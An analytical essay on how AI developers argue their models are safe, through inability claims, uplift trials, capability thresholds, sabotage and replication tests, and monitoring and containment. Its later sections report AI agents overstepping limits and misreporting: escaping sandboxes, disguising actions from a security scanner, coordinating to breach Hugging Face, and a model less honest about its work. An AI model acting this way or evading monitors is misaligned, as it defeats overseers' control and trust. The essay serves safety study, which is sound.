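Clymer and colleagues expected a system able to automate half of cognitive work to also have some dangerous abilities. If they are right, inability arguments must fail as AI becomes useful, and removing dangerous knowledge or skills would succeed only by making products nobody wants.

For specialised knowledge, the filtering experiments weaken the premise. Most paid mental work, such as writing contracts, keeping accounts and debugging software, requires no knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on this kind of knowledge because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. The side effects are mainly in neighbouring subjects. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi suppressed, the penalty on biology questions was about a seventh of the penalty on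 medical ones, and the penalty on other subjects was smaller still.

That drawback matters to a company selling to drug makers or hospitals. Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered model to the public and one with the full knowledge to trusted customers, and they found that a developer could add the missing material back without pretraining from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues describe another way to get two versions, which is to confine the knowledge to a small set of a model's parameters during training and then delete those parameters from the public copy. Either way, the developer can make an inability argument only for the public version and must rely on restraints or good dispositions for the other.

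The premise looks much stronger for general skills. To support itself on the internet, as in the example from Clymer and colleagues, a system has to program, plan, deal with people and recover from mistakes, and the same skills make an agent worth buying. Removing a small set of documents would not remove these skills, because a model learns them from a large share of its pretraining data and from later training on tasks. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or break in. Rathi and Radford call pretraining filtering a blunt instrument even for knowledge, and think it is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

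Developers might be able to remove some facts that a misbehaving system would need. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering training data to exclude research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or cheat in training, and Rathi and Radford suggest doing the same with information about how evaluators test and monitor models. Neither team tried its suggestion. A model that plans well might also guess that somebody is monitoring it, even if it has never read about monitoring.

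A system with strong general skills can also recover specialised knowledge that was removed. A system able to do half of cognitive work would be good at reading, reasoning and research, so it could look up or work out much of what a filter had kept out of its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed the filter.

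The evidence from protein models is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing one family of viruses mostly made the model worse at that family alone, so it had not been inferring that family from the others. But increasing model size still improved the filtered models' predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins, by about 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' predictions. Extra training on non-viral proteins also closed 63% of the gap between the largest filtered model and the original unfiltered one.

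Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, a model could master a dangerous subject from a few examples that the filter missed or a search tool supplied. They call for experiments on language models larger than 7 billion parameters, about the largest size that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

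## Inability claims about misuse: biology, chemistry and cyberattack

Developers' published safety claims rarely rely on deliberately removing a model's dangerous capabilities. Mostly, developers tested a model and reported that it fell short of being dangerous. For misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, they usually claimed that the model gave that person too little help to matter.

### How far developers relied on inability

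Three papers from late 2024 described this practice. Buhl and colleagues wrote that system cards, the reports that companies publish with a new model, "arguably already make inability arguments". Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on implicit or explicit inability arguments to assure the safety of current systems. Balesni and colleagues wrote that developers relied primarily on such arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

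These are the judgements of well-placed people, and none of the three teams counted or classified what companies had claimed. The teams also overlapped. Buhl helped write the Goemans paper, and Tomek Korbak of the UK's AI Security Institute worked on both that paper and Balesni's. Still, what Anthropic and OpenAI published about biology and chemistry fits the description.

The arguments were mostly implicit. A typical system card listed test results and reported that the model was below the company's threshold, without explaining why that made it safe. Goemans and colleagues thought a complete safety case for a frontier model was not yet feasible. Buhl and colleagues added that the methods for justifying a threshold, such as consulting experts and modelling threats, were at an early stage.

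Developers also used safeguards. Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons even when it considered the models too weak to need stronger protection. But refusals were not enough to show that a model was safe because, as Buhl and colleagues pointed out, people could easily get around them with jailbreaks. A company that relied on inability did not have to treat every public jailbreak as an emergency, as one relying on refusals would have, because it could argue that even a jailbroken model had too little knowledge to be dangerous.

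### Two trials in early 2024

That reply needs evidence about people as well as models. Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a model and what they could do without it, usually with only the internet.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three play attackers planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from summer 2023. Eight experts scored the written plans for biology or operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

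Plans from teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and plans from teams without one averaged 3.52, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an attacker to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time.

That conclusion is stronger than their data support. With only 12 plans, their published statistics are compatible with a model making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues gave three possible reasons for finding no difference. The participants may have lacked the expertise of real attackers, the set-up may have held them back, or the task may be very hard. If either of the first two is right, the study would have found no uplift regardless of what the models could do.

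One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. To that extent, the study measured a safeguard rather than an inability. Mouton and colleagues later added a team skilled at jailbreaking, which wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. They attributed its success to the team's careful reading of academic papers rather than to the model. The plan's score also didn't go through the experts' final round of discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

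Finally, Mouton and colleagues did not measure the margin of safety, so nobody could say how long the conclusion would last.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial with 100 people. Half had biology doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group only the internet and the other half the internet and GPT-4. The experts who had GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Participants wrote answers about five stages of creating and releasing a biological threat, and specialists marked them out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

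With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift. On nearly every task, more people reached 8 out of 10, the score OpenAI had chosen as a sign of concern, with the model than without it, but these differences were not significant either. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it.

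The experts gained more than three times as much as the students. They may have been better at using the model, or the lack of refusals may have helped them, but the trial could not distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI also noted that sessions were limited to five hours, GPT-4 had no browsing tools, and the trial was too small to detect any but very large effects. Participants answered questions but did no laboratory work.

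Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to future research.

Researchers normally test for statistical significance to avoid claiming an effect that doesn't exist. For an inability argument, the worse mistake is to miss a real effect, which is more likely in a small trial. A developer with the burden of proof would have to show that any uplift is below a harmful level. OpenAI could not do that, because it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful.

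### Turning inability into thresholds

Company policies addressed part of this problem by defining in advance which abilities would count as dangerous. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year. By 2025, Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy them. OpenAI's "High" level in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

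A policy like this makes inability a condition for release with ordinary protections. Anthropic says its policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The company therefore bears the burden of proof and must leave a margin of safety, although it decides how large that margin has to be.

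### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic could still make the inability claim for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it released in early 2025. But the model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected future models to come near the threshold soon. It decided to have stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), ready for its next frontier model.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out.

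The test results explain the uncertainty. Anthropic's system card gives these results for four of the biology tests, along with the score Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign for each.

| Test | Warning sign | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Matches the average expert (22.1%) | Reached, as it already had been by Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
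| Designing DNA that assembles correctly and evades screening | Does both for at least one pathogen | Never did both |
| Four sets of laboratory-skills questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The virology questions could no longer support an inability argument because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts, and Anthropic called the test saturated. But a high score on these questions doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon. On the questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 scored one lower than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic thought the marking was unreliable.

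Two longer virology tasks worried Anthropic more. On one of them, Opus 4 scored 0.83, against 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

Anthropic did much of this testing on "helpful-only" versions, which it had not trained to refuse, so refusals distorted the results less than in the RAND study. But the finished models did better than the helpful-only ones on one of the long tasks, so removing refusals does not guarantee that testers see a model's best performance.

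Anthropic called its decision precautionary and said that its policy allowed it to use more protection than it was sure a model needed. Read literally, though, the policy left Anthropic little choice, because it requires ASL-3 for any model that the company has not found to be well below the threshold. Anthropic said it had not found this for Opus 4.

### What replaced the claim

Under ASL-3, Anthropic's case for safety no longer depended on the model lacking dangerous knowledge. Separate language models, called classifiers, read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Slower monitoring looks for what the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to report jailbreaks. When it learns of a new one, it aims to generate many similar examples and train the classifiers on them within days or weeks. Vetted organisations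 can get exemptions for legitimate research.

Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument, though it is mainly about users getting past the safeguards. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, rather than trying to keep every dangerous fact from every user. It does so because biosecurity specialists told it that a model would contribute to misuse mostly by helping with long processes over many conversations. Anthropic admits that no classifier is perfect, and its testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might be effective.

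Anthropic's testers also found that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable. The company reasons that a model weakened this way is unlikely to help an attacker. The control argument therefore still includes a small inability argument, but it is about the model after a jailbreak.

Like any control argument, this one depends on secure weights. ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. The files are so large that copying them at that speed would give the company time to notice.

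These controls are aimed mainly at attackers other than governments. If a hostile state stole the weights, Anthropic would again have to ask how much the unprotected model could help, a question it had been unable to answer.

Anthropic still relied on inability for the next level, ASL-4. Among other evidence, it cited a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity who had tested versions of Opus 4 for two days and thought the model was unlikely to give experts a substantially concerning amount of help with new biological threats. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall improvement over Sonnet 3.7.

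Other evidence at this level was limited. Opus 4 scored 45% on a set of creative biology questions whose writers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic counted the result as weak evidence against a large increase in ability because Sonnet 3.7 had scored 41%. It acknowledged that comparing each model only with the last one is risky, since a series of small increases can cross an important threshold unnoticed.

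### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that uses tools such as a command line and can connect to a user's files. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The following month it did the same for the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering.

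Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release it without comprehensive safeguards. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, made the same point. The safeguards included training the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review.

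NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by someone who runs a website analysing AI companies' safety claims, criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls that the High level calls for. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have them.

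Independent testers can partly check an inability claim by trying to get dangerous help from a model, but they cannot see how well a company guards its weights. The public therefore has to take more on trust when a safety argument depends on safeguards instead of inability.

### Who has to prove what

While models were clearly weak, it made little difference who had the burden of proof. By mid-2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had shown neither that their best models could help someone make a weapon nor that they couldn't.

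When it is unclear whether a model has dangerous abilities, the developer can release it with ordinary protections if critics must prove the danger, but must add stronger protections or wait if it has to prove inability itself. Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger protections because they could no longer show that their models lacked these abilities, though neither claimed to have proved that the models had them.

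OpenAI's two reports on biology illustrate the change. In January 2024 the company found no significant uplift from GPT-4, and in July 2025 it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause biological harm. But the later model was much more capable, so the uncertainty was more serious, and this time OpenAI treated it as a reason to act.

Doubt about whether a model is dangerous can last a long time. Tests can no longer rule out danger once models pass them, but proving that a model helps novices would require trials in which people do the laboratory work. Anthropic remarked that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. A company that wants to release a finished product has a strong reason to add protections instead of waiting for the answer.

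A wrong claim of inability could also do more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. Unneeded classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, while the wrong claim could contribute to many deaths. If a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could guide a novice to a working weapon, few people would call the model safe, even though nobody has proved it dangerous.

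OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a High rating in 2025 but said it had no proof that AI can help novices make biological weapons, so the rating is not evidence of such proof. The lack of proof also doesn't mean that the safeguards were unnecessary.

### Novices in the laboratory

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a better test of uplift, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

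If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with anything from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the novices' success rate without the trial detecting it.

The trial is nevertheless the best evidence that models of that generation gave novices little help, since it measured what people did in the lab. Its result may mean the protections of 2025 came earlier than necessary. But the trial does not cover later models or trained scientists, who may need help with only one step.

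By 2026 Anthropic had replaced its CBRN threshold with two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It had earlier said only that it could not rule out the danger, but it now judged that its models had reached CB-1, though not CB-2. Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

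Hong and colleagues tested older models with beginners, so their results do not contradict this. For known weapons, Anthropic could no longer argue from inability and relied on safeguards instead. It kept the inability argument for novel weapons, where it has to show that the model would not significantly help even well-equipped experts.

### Cyberattack

Inability claims about cyberattack were always a matter of degree. By the time Goemans and colleagues published their cyber template in 2024, Buhl and colleagues had already noted that existing systems could help people conduct attacks. A developer could claim only that a model did not help attackers enough to be dangerous, or that it could not carry out a serious attack by itself.

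Cyber ability is also easier to test than biological ability. Evaluators can let a model attack a practice network and see directly whether it succeeds, without recruiting novices or handling a pathogen. This may shorten the period in which a company has shown neither that its model has the ability nor that it lacks it.

OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity was also a precaution. In February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated that coding model as High.

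In April the UK's AI Security Institute reported results from a cyber range, a simulated network on which evaluators can safely run attacks. A model completed all 32 steps of an attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But one genuine success is enough to disprove a claim that the model can't do the task. At a rate of 30%, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

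A cyber range is still a proxy for a real company's network, where staff may notice an intruder and respond, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended network. It does rule out the argument that the model cannot carry out a long attack from start to finish.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model at that level. In less than a month, OpenAI had gone from being unable to show that Astra lacked Critical capabilities to saying that it had them.

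OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattack, and the company said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. These safeguards restrict what people can do with the model, and agents that act outside their tests are a separate problem.

Anthropic could give up its inability claim for known biological weapons and still make one for novel weapons. OpenAI cannot do the same for Astra in cybersecurity, because its framework has no level above Critical.

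## Inability claims about systems acting on their own

The Friendly AI doctrine mainly concerns an AI that does harm in pursuit of its own goals, with no human attacker. Developers have made inability claims about this danger too, saying that their systems could not replicate (copy themselves to other computers and keep running there), scheme, sabotage their developers' work or automate AI research.

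In one way these claims are easier to support than claims about misuse, because a misused model only has to supply what its user lacks, whereas a model acting alone has to do everything itself. But they also have to cover the time before release. Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming system could do harm while the developer is still training it, testing it or using it for internal research.

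### Replication

Early in 2023 OpenAI gave ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, access to versions of GPT-4 before release. ARC Evals tested whether the model could replicate and gather resources on its own by trying it on parts of the problem, such as setting up a language model on a new server, writing a phishing message for a particular person, and hiring people online for small jobs. OpenAI reported the results in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). In one test the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

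In the experiments, GPT-4 was ineffective overall at replicating. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and noted that ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. The claim was probably still true, because the model had a wide margin of safety.

Later that year the same group, Kinniment and colleagues, tested four agents on 12 tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the group warned that this gave no good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests partway through training.

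*RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, copying them onto new computers, and staying there for a long time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest version of each. Models could rent computing power and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating. The Institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

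A model that scores 60% on the parts of a task can have a much lower chance of completing the whole. Suppose a model must pass all four stages in RepliBench and has an independent 60% chance at each. It would complete the sequence about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds would be about 75%. At 5% per stage, the chance for ten copies would be about 1 in 16,000. Real barriers are harder than test ones, so these figures are not reliable estimates for any actual model. They do show why a rise from 5% to 60% per stage matters much more for a task with several stages than for a task with one.

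Companies also differed in how firmly they promised to act if an inability claim stopped being true. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) had three tracked categories with thresholds that trigger safeguards: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards under "research categories", for which the company was still working out threat models and tests. So under that framework, finding that a model could replicate autonomously would not by itself have obliged OpenAI to act.

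### Sabotage and scheming

Sabotage may require only access and good judgement about what people will overlook, whereas replication requires many practical skills. Balesni and colleagues listed three abilities that tests for misuse usually miss: damaging other AI systems, for instance by poisoning the data used to train a safety monitor; distorting research, by faking evaluation results or leaving bad news out of a safety report; and persuading one powerful person to do something extreme.

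Anthropic had begun testing for abilities of this kind. Benton, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, tried Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four problems:

- steering people towards a bad decision without making them suspicious
- slipping bugs into a body of code without anyone noticing
- hiding a dangerous ability from testers
- undermining a system that monitors other models

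Benton and colleagues concluded that minimal safeguards were enough for these two models, but that developers would probably soon need stronger safeguards and more realistic tests. Their argument is closer to a control argument than to an inability argument, because they asked whether a model could succeed against a given set of safeguards, which they argued was the better question. In this case, weak safeguards could be enough because the models were also weak.

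Google DeepMind made the claim in its purest form. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) built 16 tests of abilities they thought a model must have to scheme successfully. Five tested stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven tested how well a model can reason about itself, its surroundings and the way people are using it. No frontier model of the time showed concerning levels of either. Phuong and colleagues then wrote a safety case arguing that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

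The outside reviewers later used the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents to challenge this safety case's premise about stealth, but Barrett and colleagues still found the case useful. They imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work beside people. The company needs an account of the model's limits before it can design checks around the model, and they used DeepMind's case as that account. They note that developers do not generally supply such cases to customers. A customer therefore has to trust the claim of inability or assume the worst about the model.

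### Automating AI research

The last ability matters because a system that could do AI research without people might produce a more capable successor, which might do the same again. This process is the closest thing in current practice to Yudkowsky's seed AI, though the systems would train new models instead of rewriting their own code.

Developers could still claim inability in this area in 2026. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Anthropic based its claim on speed, reporting that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. A doubling would mean making two years' progress in one, and a speedup lasting only a month or two would not count as sustained.

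Both claims are much narrower than the one ARC Evals could make about GPT-4. A model that falls short of full automation can still do a large share of the work. The pace of research is also hard to measure, and Anthropic is measuring its own. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was too uncertain to be decisive, so METR has to base its judgement on other evidence, such as the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

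An inability to automate research doesn't rule out sabotage. To poison its successor's training data, a system needs access to the data and a part in the work, but not the ability to run the whole project.

Anthropic's 2025 policy covered what would happen when the inability claim failed. For a model that could automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies on the forum LessWrong, quotes the wording. Anthropic thus planned to move from arguing that its models could not cause harm to arguing that they would not, or that they would be caught or stopped if they tried.

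### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described what happened when staff began using a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked, but the new model often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user told it to post the results only on an internal messaging service. The challenge's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way around restrictions that blocked outside access, then published its work. Other competitors used the method before OpenAI could withdraw it. Earlier models given the same task had not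 found a way around the restrictions and had given up on publishing.

OpenAI attributes the difference largely to persistence. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a failure shows inability only if the model was really trying, and a model that stops at the first obstacle has hardly tried. People who watched the earlier models stay in their sandboxes may therefore have mistaken a tendency to give up for a lack of skill. The models probably lacked some skill as well, but the tests could not separate the two explanations.

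In another case, a security scanner blocked the model as it was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised its actions so that the scanner would miss them, but it told the user it was doing this and said so in its written reasoning. This was not scheming by Balesni and colleagues' definition, which requires hiding the behavior from the people in charge. An argument that the model was unable to scheme might therefore have been sound, but it would have given no protection here.

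OpenAI had not anticipated either kind of behaviour in its tests before deployment. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

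### The breach of Hugging Face

A far more serious incident took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of cyber ability escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

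METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the motive was to get the answers to the test. METR, which examined the agents' reasoning, thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. METR's account deserves more weight, although it too is an inference from what the agents wrote.

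The breach refuted any claim that such systems could not leave a test environment, coordinate with each other or attack a real company without human direction. It did not show that the agents could replicate, since an agent that breaks into a company's systems still has to find computing power and survive there. It also did not show that they could automate research, so METR's judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol could still stand.

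The breach damaged arguments from restraint at least as much. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber ability, so it could hardly have relied on their having none. It relied on isolation, which failed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI concluded from the failure that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

The incident also weakens a premise of the usual case for control. Balesni and colleagues argued that a developer can show its restraints are strong by having a red team attack them, as long as the red team is better at this than the AI. They thought that condition was plausible partly because people can learn from failed attempts, while an AI usually can't because a failure would probably get it caught. But the persistent model kept making attempts for an hour, and the agents in July could learn from each other's messages.

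### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began to argue from its models' dispositions, and from restraints, before it strictly had to. In 2025 it published a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, which assessed the risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible".

Anthropic relied heavily on two general arguments. It had moderate confidence that the model had no consistent and coherent dangerous goals, and similar confidence that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Anthropic did not think these arguments were enough by themselves, so it also examined particular routes to harm one at a time, considering the obstacles a misbehaving model would meet on each.

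This argument still claims an inability, but only an inability to do something difficult reliably and unseen, and it depends on someone watching. In Balesni and colleagues' formula, the argument lowers all three factors a little, whereas the claims about early models put one factor close to zero. An error in one part therefore matters less, provided that the same mistake doesn't affect the others.

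METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Outside review matters more for claims about a model's goals than for inability claims, because the evidence about goals comes mainly from training records and internal tests that outsiders cannot see.

### How much good behaviour proves

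Most evidence about a model's dispositions comes from watching what it does when it could misbehave. Evaluators build honeypots, which are fake opportunities to do so, such as an apparent way for the model to copy its own weights to an outside server. If the model never takes one, that is some evidence that it is not disposed to misbehave.

Balesni and colleagues list several reasons why good behaviour in honeypot tests may be weak evidence. The model may recognise the honeypot, or it may believe the opportunity is real but think it too risky. It may also act on only a small fraction of its opportunities, say 1 in 10,000. Such a model would pass 1,000 honeypots about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but would misbehave about 100 times over a million real opportunities. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 30,000 convincing honeypots in a row with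 no misbehaviour.

By 2026, evidence about alignment, meaning good dispositions, was at least good enough to stop a release. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

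Bad results like these are more informative than good ones. A model that deceives testers has shown that it will deceive, but one that doesn't might still do so on other occasions.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

After the breach OpenAI concentrated on restraint. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied the behaviour of smaller ones. Mowshowitz reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

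Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, or they are expected to pause the work. The system adds about 20% to the computation used by whatever it monitors. Together the two limits allow up to an hour, as long as the persistent model took to find a way out, although that hour should start with its first suspicious attempts.

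In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists the argument's three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring.

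In alignment training, the developer removes flawed exercises that reward a model for cheating. It also tracks how well the model can tell that it is being tested, and must stop training if that ability reaches a set level. The automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning. If they did, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the monitors would lose their best source of evidence. For containment, the developer attacks its own sandboxes to find gaps before a model in training does. It also keeps records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, much like the record of an AI's thoughts that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. For monitoring, OpenAI wants a live system that catches nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds.

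卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the company also added rules for its own staff. Someone outside the team responsible for the safety case must look for holes in the argument, write a dissent and estimate the risk separately. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. The run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Clymer and colleagues had warned that developers might need to look for ways their own arguments fail, and the dissent rule gives that job to a named person.

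The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz thought that following all of them would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This is a good suggestion because a blocked attempt is strong evidence about the model's dispositions, and a developer who counts only successful attempts will not learn of the problem until the restraints fail.

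### Where the weight now falls

The two companies' arguments use the same materials in different proportions.

| Argument | Inability | Observed dispositions | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Large: the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unseen | Large: it probably had no coherent dangerous goals | Supporting: assessed for each route to harm |
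| OpenAI's guidelines for training (September 2026) | Almost none, except that monitoring assumes the model cannot hide what it is doing | Some: training and tests aim to reduce misbehaviour | Most: containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI's account of released models (November 2026) | Almost none, with the same exception | More than in training | Controls on the whole system, including monitoring |

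Part of the difference is timing, since Anthropic was assessing a finished, weaker model a year earlier. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system controls after release. It says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A finished model's dispositions have at least been tested, while a half-trained model's may change from week to week.

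The restraints are still weak in places. OpenAI had paused training again in September, after a model in training exploited a mistake in the company's settings to reach the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Reuters) that training restarted on 1 October with internet access barred. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

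OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes, reach the internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a sensible response to the worry that human red teams can't keep up, but sandbagging is again a problem. A model could deliberately leave a gap unreported, so the test is better at finding gaps than at showing that there are none.

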